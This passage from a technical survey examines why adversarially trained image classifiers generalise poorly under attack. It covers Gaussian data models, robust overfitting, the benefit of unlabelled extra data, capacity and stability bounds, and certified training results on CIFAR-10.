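Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and z is independent standard normal noise. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, a single coordinate gives little information about the class, but all d together give a lot.

One training example is enough for a low ordinary error. The learner sets w = y·x, which equals θ plus noise, and predicts the sign of w·x′ for a new input x′. θ contributes a term of size about d to w·x′. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of about σ²√d. Since σ² is at most a constant times √d, this standard deviation is at most a constant times d. If the constant is small enough, the noise rarely changes the sign of w·x′, and the error is below 1%.

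An adversary prevents the cancellation by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the drop is about 0.8·ε·σ·d. In high dimensions σ can be large, and the drop then exceeds the signal d even when ε is small. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the drop below d, the learner needs on the order of ε²σ² examples, which grows like ε²√d.

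For a linear classifier the exact error is

> robust error = Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error. With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, σ = 4 and every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, the formula gives roughly these values:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
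| 1 | under 0.1% | 98% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 26% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A classifier with θ as its weights would have almost no robust error here, so the failure with one example is entirely due to a lack of data.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. They draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution. Given the training examples, new positive inputs are centred on an estimate of θ, and new negative inputs have the same spread around its negative. With few examples, every coordinate of this estimate is small. If none exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract the estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The coordinates are all this small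 with high probability when the number of examples n is at most a constant times ε²√d / log d.

For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so under this model robustness might need up to a few dozen times as many examples as ordinary learning. But the lower bound proves very little at this dimension. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the bound with explicit constants. If one example is enough for ordinary learning, the restated bound rules out robust learning from ε²√d / (8 log d) examples or fewer. For ε = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.2, which is less than one example. It reaches one example only at about 145,000 coordinates, roughly the number in a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

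We also can't insert a radius of 8/255 into the model directly, because its ε is relative to class means of size 1 and it treats all coordinates as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels are correlated. The model shows that a lack of data can destroy robustness while leaving ordinary accuracy intact, but it doesn't predict the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10.

### Why the dataset matters

A second model by Schmidt and colleagues suggests why MNIST is easier. Every coordinate is now exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. As before, one example is enough for a low ordinary error, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, a nonlinear step, undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too.

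Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values matter.

They also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a dataset with more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. Benign accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. This result on real photographs agrees with the Gaussian model's main prediction, but it does not show that the model's mechanism is the cause.

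### Robust overfitting

The gap also depends on how long training lasts. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms test accuracy, even after the network fits every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on the test set, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust error on the training set kept falling.

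They found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows test accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ImageNet result comes from further training an existing network, and it fluctuated with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, benign test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so a mismatch between attacks does not explain the drop in robust accuracy.

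*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at the larger radii and relatively mild at 2/255.

Early stopping avoids most of the loss. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the network that did best. With a smaller residual network, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, against 53.3% for the best network chosen on the test set itself. No other remedy did as well on its own when training ran to the end:

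- Penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0%.
- Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%.
- Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 51.2%.

Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but also overfitted. Early stopping accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% published for TRADES, a newer method whose result also relied on an early checkpoint.

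Weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's recent weights, helps only partly. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that it raised robust accuracy, but the averaged network still got worse after the learning rate dropped. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the effect of averaging may also depend strongly on when it starts and how quickly old weights lose influence.

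Averaging worked better with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. CutMix alone stopped the late decline in robust accuracy but did not raise the peak. When it was combined with averaging, robust accuracy kept rising throughout training. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the average as an ensemble of recent networks, which works best when its members are about equally good. Their best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy at 8/255 without external data.

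### Additional images, with or without labels

Additional images raise robust accuracy more than any of these remedies. Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 images resembling CIFAR-10 from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. They used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to predict the images' labels, then robustly trained a second network on both sets. Under the strongest attack they tried at 8/255, the second network's accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Benign accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images labelled in this way.

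The images help only if the network is trained robustly on them. When Carmon and colleagues used the same images in ordinary training, the network reached 96.4% benign accuracy but 0% accuracy under attack.

Extra training images improve robustness almost as much without true labels as with them. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and replacing the guesses with true labels added at most one more point. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images and reached 32.5% accuracy under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, about 94% of the improvement they got when the added images had true labels, which raised accuracy to 55.5%.

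One explanation is that robustness mainly requires predictions to stay the same near natural images, and training can enforce this without knowing the correct class. Uesato and colleagues point to an adversarially trained network whose accuracy fell from 87% on benign images to 46% under attack. It misclassified only 13% of test images without an attack, but another 41% when attacked. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, in the Gaussian model, a learner with just enough labels for ordinary accuracy can guess the labels of unlabelled data well enough to become robust. It needs only a constant factor more inputs than a learner given every label.

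Generated images can serve the same purpose. Brau and colleagues cite a network trained on 300 million of them that reaches 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That network also differs from the 2018 network in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the data. Additional images can also help certified training, but the evidence for that is separate.

### When more data widens a different gap

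More data can also widen the gap in benign performance between a robustly trained classifier and an ordinary one. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study this gap as the difference in loss on unperturbed test data. It is a different quantity from the robust generalisation gap.

Their classifiers are linear, with a limit on the size of each weight, and their loss is −y(w·x). In the Gaussian version, ordinary training sets each weight w_j to the largest allowed size, with the same sign as the average of y·x_j over the training data. Robust training does the same if that average exceeds ε in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the adversary could cancel the coordinate's contribution, and these zero weights cause the gap.

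Suppose one coordinate has a true mean of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 and a weight limit of 1. At ε = 0.5, the expected gap is about 0.01 with one training example, rises to 0.12 with 14 and falls below 0.01 with 100. At first, more data mainly help the ordinary classifier find the correct sign. Later, the training average settles near 1, well above ε, and robust training stops ignoring the coordinate.

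If ε is smaller than the true mean of every informative coordinate, the gap therefore widens at first, then narrows and finally vanishes. It widens for longer as ε approaches the mean and as the noise increases. If ε is larger than all the means, the gap never narrows. More data only make it more certain that each coordinate's average is below ε, so robust training ignores every coordinate. With ε this large, the adversary can move the centre of each class past the midpoint between the classes.

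Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with two-valued coordinates, where the gap oscillates around a curve that either rises throughout or rises and then falls. They conclude that existing adversarial training provably cannot avoid the trade-off between robustness and benign performance. That conclusion is too strong for small radii, where their theorem implies that the gap disappears with enough data.

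The practical results on CIFAR-10 look more like the narrowing phase. Without extra images, TRADES is about 11 points below the 96% benign accuracy that Uesato and colleagues cite for ordinary networks. With 500,000 extra images, the robust network of Carmon and colleagues is 6.7 points below the ordinary network trained on the same images. The comparison is rough because the architectures and training methods differ. The remaining gap also varies between datasets. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust networks at radius 8/255 average 5.9 points below the best ordinary benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 points below it on CIFAR-100.

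### What a theory has to explain

Network size and the number of training images cannot by themselves determine how well robustness generalises. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, both stay fixed while robust test accuracy falls by 8 points and benign accuracy rises slightly. A theory also has to account for the weights that training reaches and treat robust and benign accuracy differently.

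A theory of robust generalisation must also explain partial success. The 2018 network fitted its training set completely, but it also withstood attack on nearly half of the unseen images. A theory that treats fitting the training set under attack as mere memorisation would not predict this, and one that predicts a small gap whenever training succeeds would be wrong about the remaining images. The theory must also predict a small gap for MNIST and a large one for CIFAR-10, so it needs some measure of how the data are arranged as well as how many examples there are.

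## What do theories of generalisation explain about robust training?

No existing theory predicts how large the robust generalisation gap will be on real photographs. The most general bounds allow gaps far above 100%, so they rule nothing out. More specific models show how a gap can arise, but some predict that a network under attack will do no better than guessing on unseen inputs, whereas real networks still classify about half or more correctly. Nearly all of this theory concerns adversarial training.

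### Capacity bounds for linear classifiers

A capacity bound limits the gap for every classifier in a class at once, so it also covers whichever one training selects. Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well the class can match random signs. Give each of the n training inputs a sign σ, +1 or −1 at random, and find the classifier whose outputs agree best with the signs. The average agreement over many draws is the complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, every classifier in the class satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

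> test loss ≤ training loss + 2 · (complexity of the losses) + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, the last term is only 0.018, so the guarantee depends on the complexity. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) applied this approach to the worst-case loss.

For a linear classifier the worst case has a simple formula. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and its margin on an input with label y is y·(w·x). As in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the strongest attack lowers this margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

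> worst-case margin = y·(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

IBP computes exactly this value for a linear classifier, so adversarial and certified training coincide here. The complexity of the worst-case margins is

> E [ max over w of (1/n) · ( w·Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ · Σ σᵢ ) ].

Without the ε term, this is the ordinary complexity. The ε term helps the maximum only when the signs add up to a negative number, and the average size of that negative part is at most √n/2. The extra complexity is therefore at most

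> ε · (largest allowed ‖w‖₁) / (2√n).

The complexity also cannot fall below the ordinary one if the class contains −w whenever it contains w. The proof pairs each draw of signs with its reverse and uses w for one and −w for the other, so the ε terms cancel and the ordinary agreement remains.

The extra term depends on how the class limits its weights. If ‖w‖₁ is at most M, the term is εM/(2√n), which does not depend on the number of input coordinates d. If only the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ is at most M, then ‖w‖₁ can reach M√d, and the term grows with √d. Yin and colleagues proved that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless the class bounds ‖w‖₁, and they suggested limiting ‖w‖₁ to improve robust generalisation. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the analysis to perturbations in any ℓp norm. For example,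 an ℓ2 adversary reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂, so the extra term does not depend on d if the class bounds ‖w‖₂.

For photographs, the extra term is small next to the ordinary one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If their typical size is 0.5, the image has a Euclidean length of about 28, and the ordinary complexity under a Euclidean limit is at most about 28M/√n. At ε = 8/255 the adversary adds at most 0.87M/√n, about 3% of that. A linear capacity bound therefore gives no reason to expect a robust gap several times the ordinary one.

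### A capacity bound for deep networks

Ordinary proofs go through a network layer by layer and rely on the training inputs staying fixed. But the worst-case input changes whenever the weights change, and in a deep network it has no simple formula. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, proving what they describe as the first bound on adversarial Rademacher complexity for deep networks.

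Theories of generalisation can cover robust training by comparing two networks at one point. Suppose network f has a higher worst-case loss on an input than network g, and reaches it at x*. The worst-case loss of g is at least its loss at x*, so the two worst-case losses differ by no more than the ordinary losses at x*. Networks with similar weights have similar ordinary losses throughout the box of allowed perturbations, so their worst-case losses are also similar. To bound the generalisation gap, it is then enough to count how many weight settings differ noticeably. For example, with one input of size at most B, perturbations of size at most ε, and a single weight between −M and M, a grid of about M(B + ε)/ζ weights represents all worst-case outputs to within ζ. Without an adversary, about MB/ζ weights are enough.

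For a network with l layers of width at most h, the bound is

> complexity ≤ constant × (B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂…M_l / √n.

B is the largest size of an input, and M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). With several classes, the bound also involves dividing by the required margin γ. Xiao and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same factors except h and √(l log l), for one activation function and dataset. Any bound that covers every network with these norms must therefore include their product.

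They tested the account on VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no attack | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | PGD attack | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | no attack | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | PGD attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

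The ordinary network has no robust gap only because it fails on every attacked image, in both training and testing. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also produced larger weight norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training. They link these norms to the rise in the ordinary gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points, and link the further rise to 58.90 points to the factors outside the norm product, which they call inherent to adversarial training.

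The formula doesn't support the latter explanation. For ℓ∞ attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1, ε enters the bound as 1 + ε, which raises it by about 3% at ε = 8/255. The larger difference comes from the factor h√(log l), which is in their adversarial bound but not in the older ordinary bound they compare it with. That factor would remain at ε = 0, where the adversarial and ordinary generalisation gaps are the same by definition, so it comes from a difference between the two proofs rather than from the attack.

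Weight norms correlate with the generalisation gap, but experiments that change the norms only partly support a causal link. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the gap but also made the training images harder to fit, and training failed completely at a penalty of 0.01. Rice and colleagues had also found that such penalties achieve less robust accuracy than early stopping.

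The generalisation gap cannot exceed 1, but Xiao and colleagues report values of the bound above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, reducing it from 10⁹ to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many images if the norms and margins stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that norm-based bounds for ordinary training have the same weakness.

### Robust learning may require leaving the class

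Another question in learning theory is whether any number of examples is enough for robust training to generalise. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough data, any classifier in the class that fits the training set also does well on new inputs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails for robustness.

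A finite version of their construction shows why. It uses 300 inputs, all labelled positive, whose boxes do not overlap. For every choice of 100 boxes, the class has one classifier that outputs "negative" at a single point in each chosen box, away from the input, and "positive" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a negative point. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that both output "negative" at the same point.

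Suppose that only 200 of the inputs ever occur, each equally often. The classifier with its flaws in the other 100 boxes is perfectly robust. A learner trained on 100 of the 200 inputs can reach a robust training error of 0 by choosing a classifier with no flaws in the boxes of those 100 inputs. The classifier's 100 flaws must then lie among the other 200 boxes, and the training data do not show which of these belong to inputs that occur. On average, about 50 flaws will fall in the boxes of inputs that occur, for a robust test error of 25%. Benign accuracy is 100% throughout.

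A classifier that always answers "positive" would be perfectly robust, but it is not in the class. A learner is called proper if it must output a member of the class, and improper otherwise. Montasser and colleagues combined constructions of this kind for every sample size into a single class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of examples.

They also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension. It trains classifiers on small subsets of the data, minimising robust training error on each subset, and combines them by majority vote. A boosting procedure selects the classifiers so that their vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training input. A small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the combined classifier, and classifiers with this property generalise. The number of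 examples needed may grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although for linear classifiers it grows only about quadratically.

This matters for training a single network because adversarial training searches for weights within a fixed architecture, which makes it a proper learner. Even reducing the robust training error to 0 gives no general guarantee of robustness on new inputs. An ensemble of networks might do better than any of its members, but an ensemble is itself a larger network, so whether a method counts as proper depends on how the class is defined.

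The theorem doesn't show that image classifiers suffer from this problem. For networks of fixed size with bounded weights, the bound of Xiao and colleagues shrinks to 0 as the data grow, so if such a network fits the data with a margin, the failure cannot persist with unlimited data. Digital images are another exception. If the adversary can only produce ordinary 8-bit images, each colour value has at most 17 options at a radius of 8/255, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² perturbed images. When the number of perturbations, k, is finite, the VC dimension relevant to robust learning exceeds the ordinary one by at most a factor of about log k, which here is about 12,600. Proper learning therefore works in principle, but the guarantee may require thousands of times as much data.

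A slightly weaker goal makes the problem easier. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) ask for robustness at radius r but compare the learner with the best classifier in the class at a somewhat larger radius, (1 + γ)r. Their learner minimises robust training error at the larger radius. At test time it returns the majority label in a ball of radius γr around the input. The number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the VC dimension, the number of coordinates and log(1/γ). In the example above, the vote removes every flaw, because a single negative point cannot change the majority label in a ball. They also proved that proper learners can still fail under this weaker goal, so a step like the vote is necessary.

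None of these results gives a number for CIFAR-10. Robust learning does not even require a finite VC dimension. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them. Ashtiani and colleagues note that a later criterion is exact but involves potentially infinite graphs, and that nobody has found a simpler one.

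### Stability, privacy and PAC-Bayes bounds

Capacity bounds cover every network in a class, including networks that training would never produce. Stability bounds depend on the training algorithm instead. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any input by at most a small amount β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β.

Robust training is harder to keep stable because its loss has kinks. For a linear classifier, the term ε‖w‖₁ contributes a slope of +ε or −ε for each weight, which jumps by 2ε when the weight passes through 0. Two training runs with almost identical weights can therefore take noticeably different steps. According to *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023), stability analyses by Xing et al. (2021) and Xiao et al. (2022) suggest that the robust gap grows with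 the number of training steps.

This matches the general direction of robust overfitting but not its timing. Each step moves the weights by at most the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so arguments of this kind usually give bounds that grow with the sum of the learning rates. Cutting the learning rate should slow that growth, but in the experiments by Rice and colleagues, robust test accuracy began to fall shortly after such a cut. The true gap can grow fast while an upper bound on it grows slowly, so the result doesn't contradict the bound, but the bound doesn't explain why the decline starts when it does.

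He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, use gradients to measure the influence of single examples. They define robustified intensity as the ratio of the largest gradient in adversarial training to the largest in ordinary training at the same step, averaged over all steps. A larger ratio means that one example can move the weights further. Using a model of the random noise in the gradients, they prove that adversarial training satisfies a form of differential privacy, which limits how much an outsider can learn about any one example. This guarantee weakens as the intensity rises. They use the guarantee to derive a generalisation bound that shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and does not explicitly depend on the number of weights.

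They report that the measured gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rise with the intensity, as the theory predicts. But their theorem concerns the gap on unperturbed inputs, so it bears on why VGG-19's benign gap grew from 10 to 26 points but does not explain the 59-point robust gap.

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a random network, drawn from a distribution Q around the trained weights, and compare Q with a distribution P fixed before training. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

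> average gap ≤ √( (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL measures how far Q has moved from P. The bound is small if training needs to specify the weights only roughly. It applies to the worst-case error as well, provided the error stays low when the weights are slightly randomised. With 50,000 images, a guarantee that the gap is below 59 points requires a KL of at most about 35,000, which is far less than one unit per weight in a network with millions of weights.

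Farnia et al. (2018) and Xiao et al. (2023) extended PAC-Bayes bounds to adversarial training. Their bounds express the distance between Q and P through norms of the weight matrices, so they again have the problem of very large norm products.

### Bias and variance

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured the error instead of bounding it. Networks trained on different samples of the same data can make different predictions on a test input. The variance is how much these predictions differ, and the bias is the squared error of their average. They estimated both by splitting the training set in two and training on each half, for a range of radii.

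The bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit all its training images under attack. Both patterns appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main measurements are of error on unperturbed test images, so they relate more directly to the loss of benign accuracy from robust training than to the robust gap.

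High bias means that networks trained on different images tend to make the same mistakes. This is surprising in networks with no training error, because fitting the training set perfectly usually goes with low bias and high variance. Yu and colleagues infer that adversarial training implicitly restricts the solutions, but they do not identify how.

They then used the two curves to test simpler explanations:

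- A common picture shows points in a plane with a small box around each. The decision boundary has to wind between the boxes, and it becomes more jagged as they grow. In experiments on such data the variance only rose. With 20 coordinates instead of two, it rose and fell as it does on images, so the picture in the plane is misleading.
- Logistic regression, a linear method, already gives a variance curve with the right shape on Gaussian data. Nonlinearity is therefore not needed for the peak.
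- Adding fresh random noise to the images at every step reproduces the pattern, but adding noise once before training does not. The perturbations have to keep changing, but an attacker need not choose them.

In the same measurements, the known remedies affect bias and variance differently. Early stopping lowers the variance and slightly raises the bias, and widening the network beyond a certain point hardly reduces the bias. Additional unlabelled images lower both, while starting from an adversarially pretrained network mainly lowers the bias. This fits the evidence that extra images help more than early stopping does. The decomposition doesn't predict how large the bias should be on a given dataset, so it is more a way to test theories than a theory itself.

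### How large a robust network must be

A network might also fail because no network of its size can be robust on unseen inputs. Binghui Li and colleagues (2022) showed that, even for some linearly separable data, robust generalisation requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates D. Li and Li extended this to data that a moderately large network can classify accurately but not robustly. In both results the classes are more than two radii apart, so a robust classifier exists.

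Fitting the training set robustly takes far fewer parameters. Li and Li start from an accurate classifier that is not robust and change it only inside the boxes around the N training inputs, where it returns the training label. The result has high benign accuracy and no robust training error. Outside those boxes it is as vulnerable as before, so its robust test error stays high. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the new classifier needs roughly N·D more parameters than the original, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10.

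This explains how a network can have high benign test accuracy and fit attacked training images almost perfectly, yet have poor robustness on new images. Training may produce such a network simply because one exists at a size where no robust network does.

Experiments with networks of different sizes partly fit this account. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Li and Li found that small convolutional networks gave every digit the same label after adversarial training, although they were accurate after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, widening a residual network from 1 to 10 times its base width raised accuracy on attacked training images from 64% to nearly 100%. The robust gap remained large at first and shrank gradually in the largest networks. But an optimiser that fails to find good weights in a small network would produce similar results, so the experiments don't show that size itself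 is the obstacle.

The exponential lower bound holds for a specially constructed distribution, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it. Networks of practical size can also exceed the 47% achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2018, since the best network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75%.

### Signal first, noise later

Li and Li also tracked the training process in a simplified model. Each input consists of several patches, like the regions of an image. One patch contains a signal of strength α, whose sign gives the class. The other patches contain random noise unrelated to the class. During training, the adversary can weaken the signal by δ, which is only slightly less than α, and does not change the other patches. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network.

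A simplified linear calculation shows how a network can classify attacked training inputs correctly but fail on new inputs under attack. Suppose the signal has strength 1 and the adversary removes 0.99 of it. If the network gives the signal a weight of 5, an unperturbed input gets a score of 5 for the correct class and an attacked one gets 0.05. The network can raise the score of an attacked training input to about 5 by also learning that input's particular noise. A new input has different noise, to which the network responds more or less at random. The signal's score of 5 outweighs this response when the new input is unperturbed, but the 0.05 left after an attack is too small to do so.

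Li and Li proved that training passes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it classifies unperturbed inputs well.
2. The signal weight almost stops growing, because attacked inputs contain too little signal to produce a useful gradient.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training input, and the robust training error falls towards 0.

Benign test error ends up close to 0, but robust test error ends up at about 50% or more, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

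In this model the noise is perpendicular to the signal, so a classifier that measured only the signal would be correct on every input that the training adversary can produce. A small robust network therefore exists, but gradient descent doesn't find it, so a lack of size doesn't cause the failure here. The arguments about network size and about training give two different reasons for the same pattern.

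The phases may also explain why extra images help. According to the proof's estimates, the number of passes through the data needed to learn the signal does not depend on the number of training inputs, but the number needed to memorise the noise grows roughly in proportion to it. But the theorem describes only the end of training, so it doesn't prove that stopping before the third phase would give a more robust network.

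Li and Li checked the model on 20 artificial training inputs. Training accuracy reached 100% with and without an attack, while test accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. However, the perturbation radius equalled the signal strength, so the adversary could erase the signal and make the two classes look the same. No classifier could exceed 50% under such an attack. The experiment therefore shows memorisation, but it does not show that training missed an available robust classifier.

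### Which accounts allow for partial success

The norm bounds and the learnability theorems hold whether a network withstands attack on none of the new images or on half of them. They limit what anyone can guarantee, and they show that a low robust training error is not enough to ensure robustness on new images. The lower bound on network size and the three-phase model go further and show robust generalisation failing, but in the three-phase model the failure is total, because every input has the same signal strength and the adversary can remove nearly all of the signal.

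In real images, the strength of the useful signal probably varies. If a perturbation of 8/255 erases the signal in some photographs but leaves enough of it in others, the network would remain robust on the latter. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so even a perturbation of 0.3 leaves much of the signal intact, which would explain the small gap there. The amount of data also matters in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where robust error falls gradually as more examples make the weights less noisy. These two mechanisms come closest to explaining partial success, although extending the three-phase model to signals of varying strength is a conjecture.

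One could test the conjecture by training networks on separate samples and comparing which images they fail on under attack. If weak signals cause most failures, the networks should fail on the same images, which would appear as bias. If memorised noise causes most failures, they should fail on different images, which would appear as variance. Yu and colleagues found that bias dominates on unperturbed images, which points towards weak signals but is only indirect evidence about images under attack. None of these models yet predicts robust accuracy from measured properties of CIFAR-10, so there is no prediction to compare with the 47% of 2018 or the 75% of today's best networks.

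## Does certified training generalise differently from adversarial training?

Certified training mainly underfits, while adversarial training of large networks mainly overfits. A large adversarially trained network withstands attacks on nearly all its training images but on only about half of the test images. With certified training, accuracy drops less from training to test images, but the network misclassifies or cannot be certified on many of its training images. Extra data can therefore close only a small part of the gap between certified and benign accuracy.

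### Accuracy on the training images

Comparing the two gaps directly would require certified accuracies on both training and test images, which papers seldom report together. For IBP training, Mao, Müller and colleagues found that certified training accuracy drops beyond seven layers, which is direct evidence of underfitting.

The accuracies reported in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) put an upper limit on the certified gap, the difference between certified accuracy on training and test images. One of the paper's networks, SortNet, has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 53.4% benign and 39.7% certified accuracy on test images. Its benign accuracy was 4.2 points higher on training images, or only about 57.5%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed benign accuracy, so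 the certified gap was at most about 57.5 − 39.7 = 17.8 points.

That network used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Without dropout, the benign gap grew to 12.9 points and, by the same calculation, the certified gap is at most 31.5 points. The network trained without dropout still misclassified about 31% of its training images with no attack.

Part of the contrast comes from network size. Small adversarially trained networks also underfit. In Li and Li's experiments, the narrowest residual network withstood attacks on only 64% of its training images.

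Certified accuracy also hardly declines late in training. Altstidl and colleagues compared the best and last epochs of each run and always found a difference of less than 0.5 points. In Rice and colleagues' adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, the corresponding drop was 8 points.

### Training with generated images

If a shortage of data caused most of the gap, adding images should close it. Altstidl and colleagues tested this with images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They added between 50,000 and 10 million generated images to the training data of four kinds of Lipschitz-constrained network. Each epoch contained as many images as the original training set, 30% real and 70% generated. The table gives the highest certified accuracy for each network with and without generated images, and the benign accuracy of the same run.

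| Network | Norm and radius | Certified, without | Certified, with | Benign, without | Benign, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 53.38% | 53.29% |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 37.44% | 41.78% | 56.09% | 54.75% |
| ℓ∞-distance net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% | 57.34% | 62.02% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% | 77.21% | 81.42% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 79.33% | 80.28% |

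The best results exceeded the best earlier published ones by 1.39 points in the ℓ∞ setting and 3.95 points in the ℓ2 setting. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The ℓ∞ improvement over earlier work is therefore only slightly larger than that variation, but most gains within each row are well above it.

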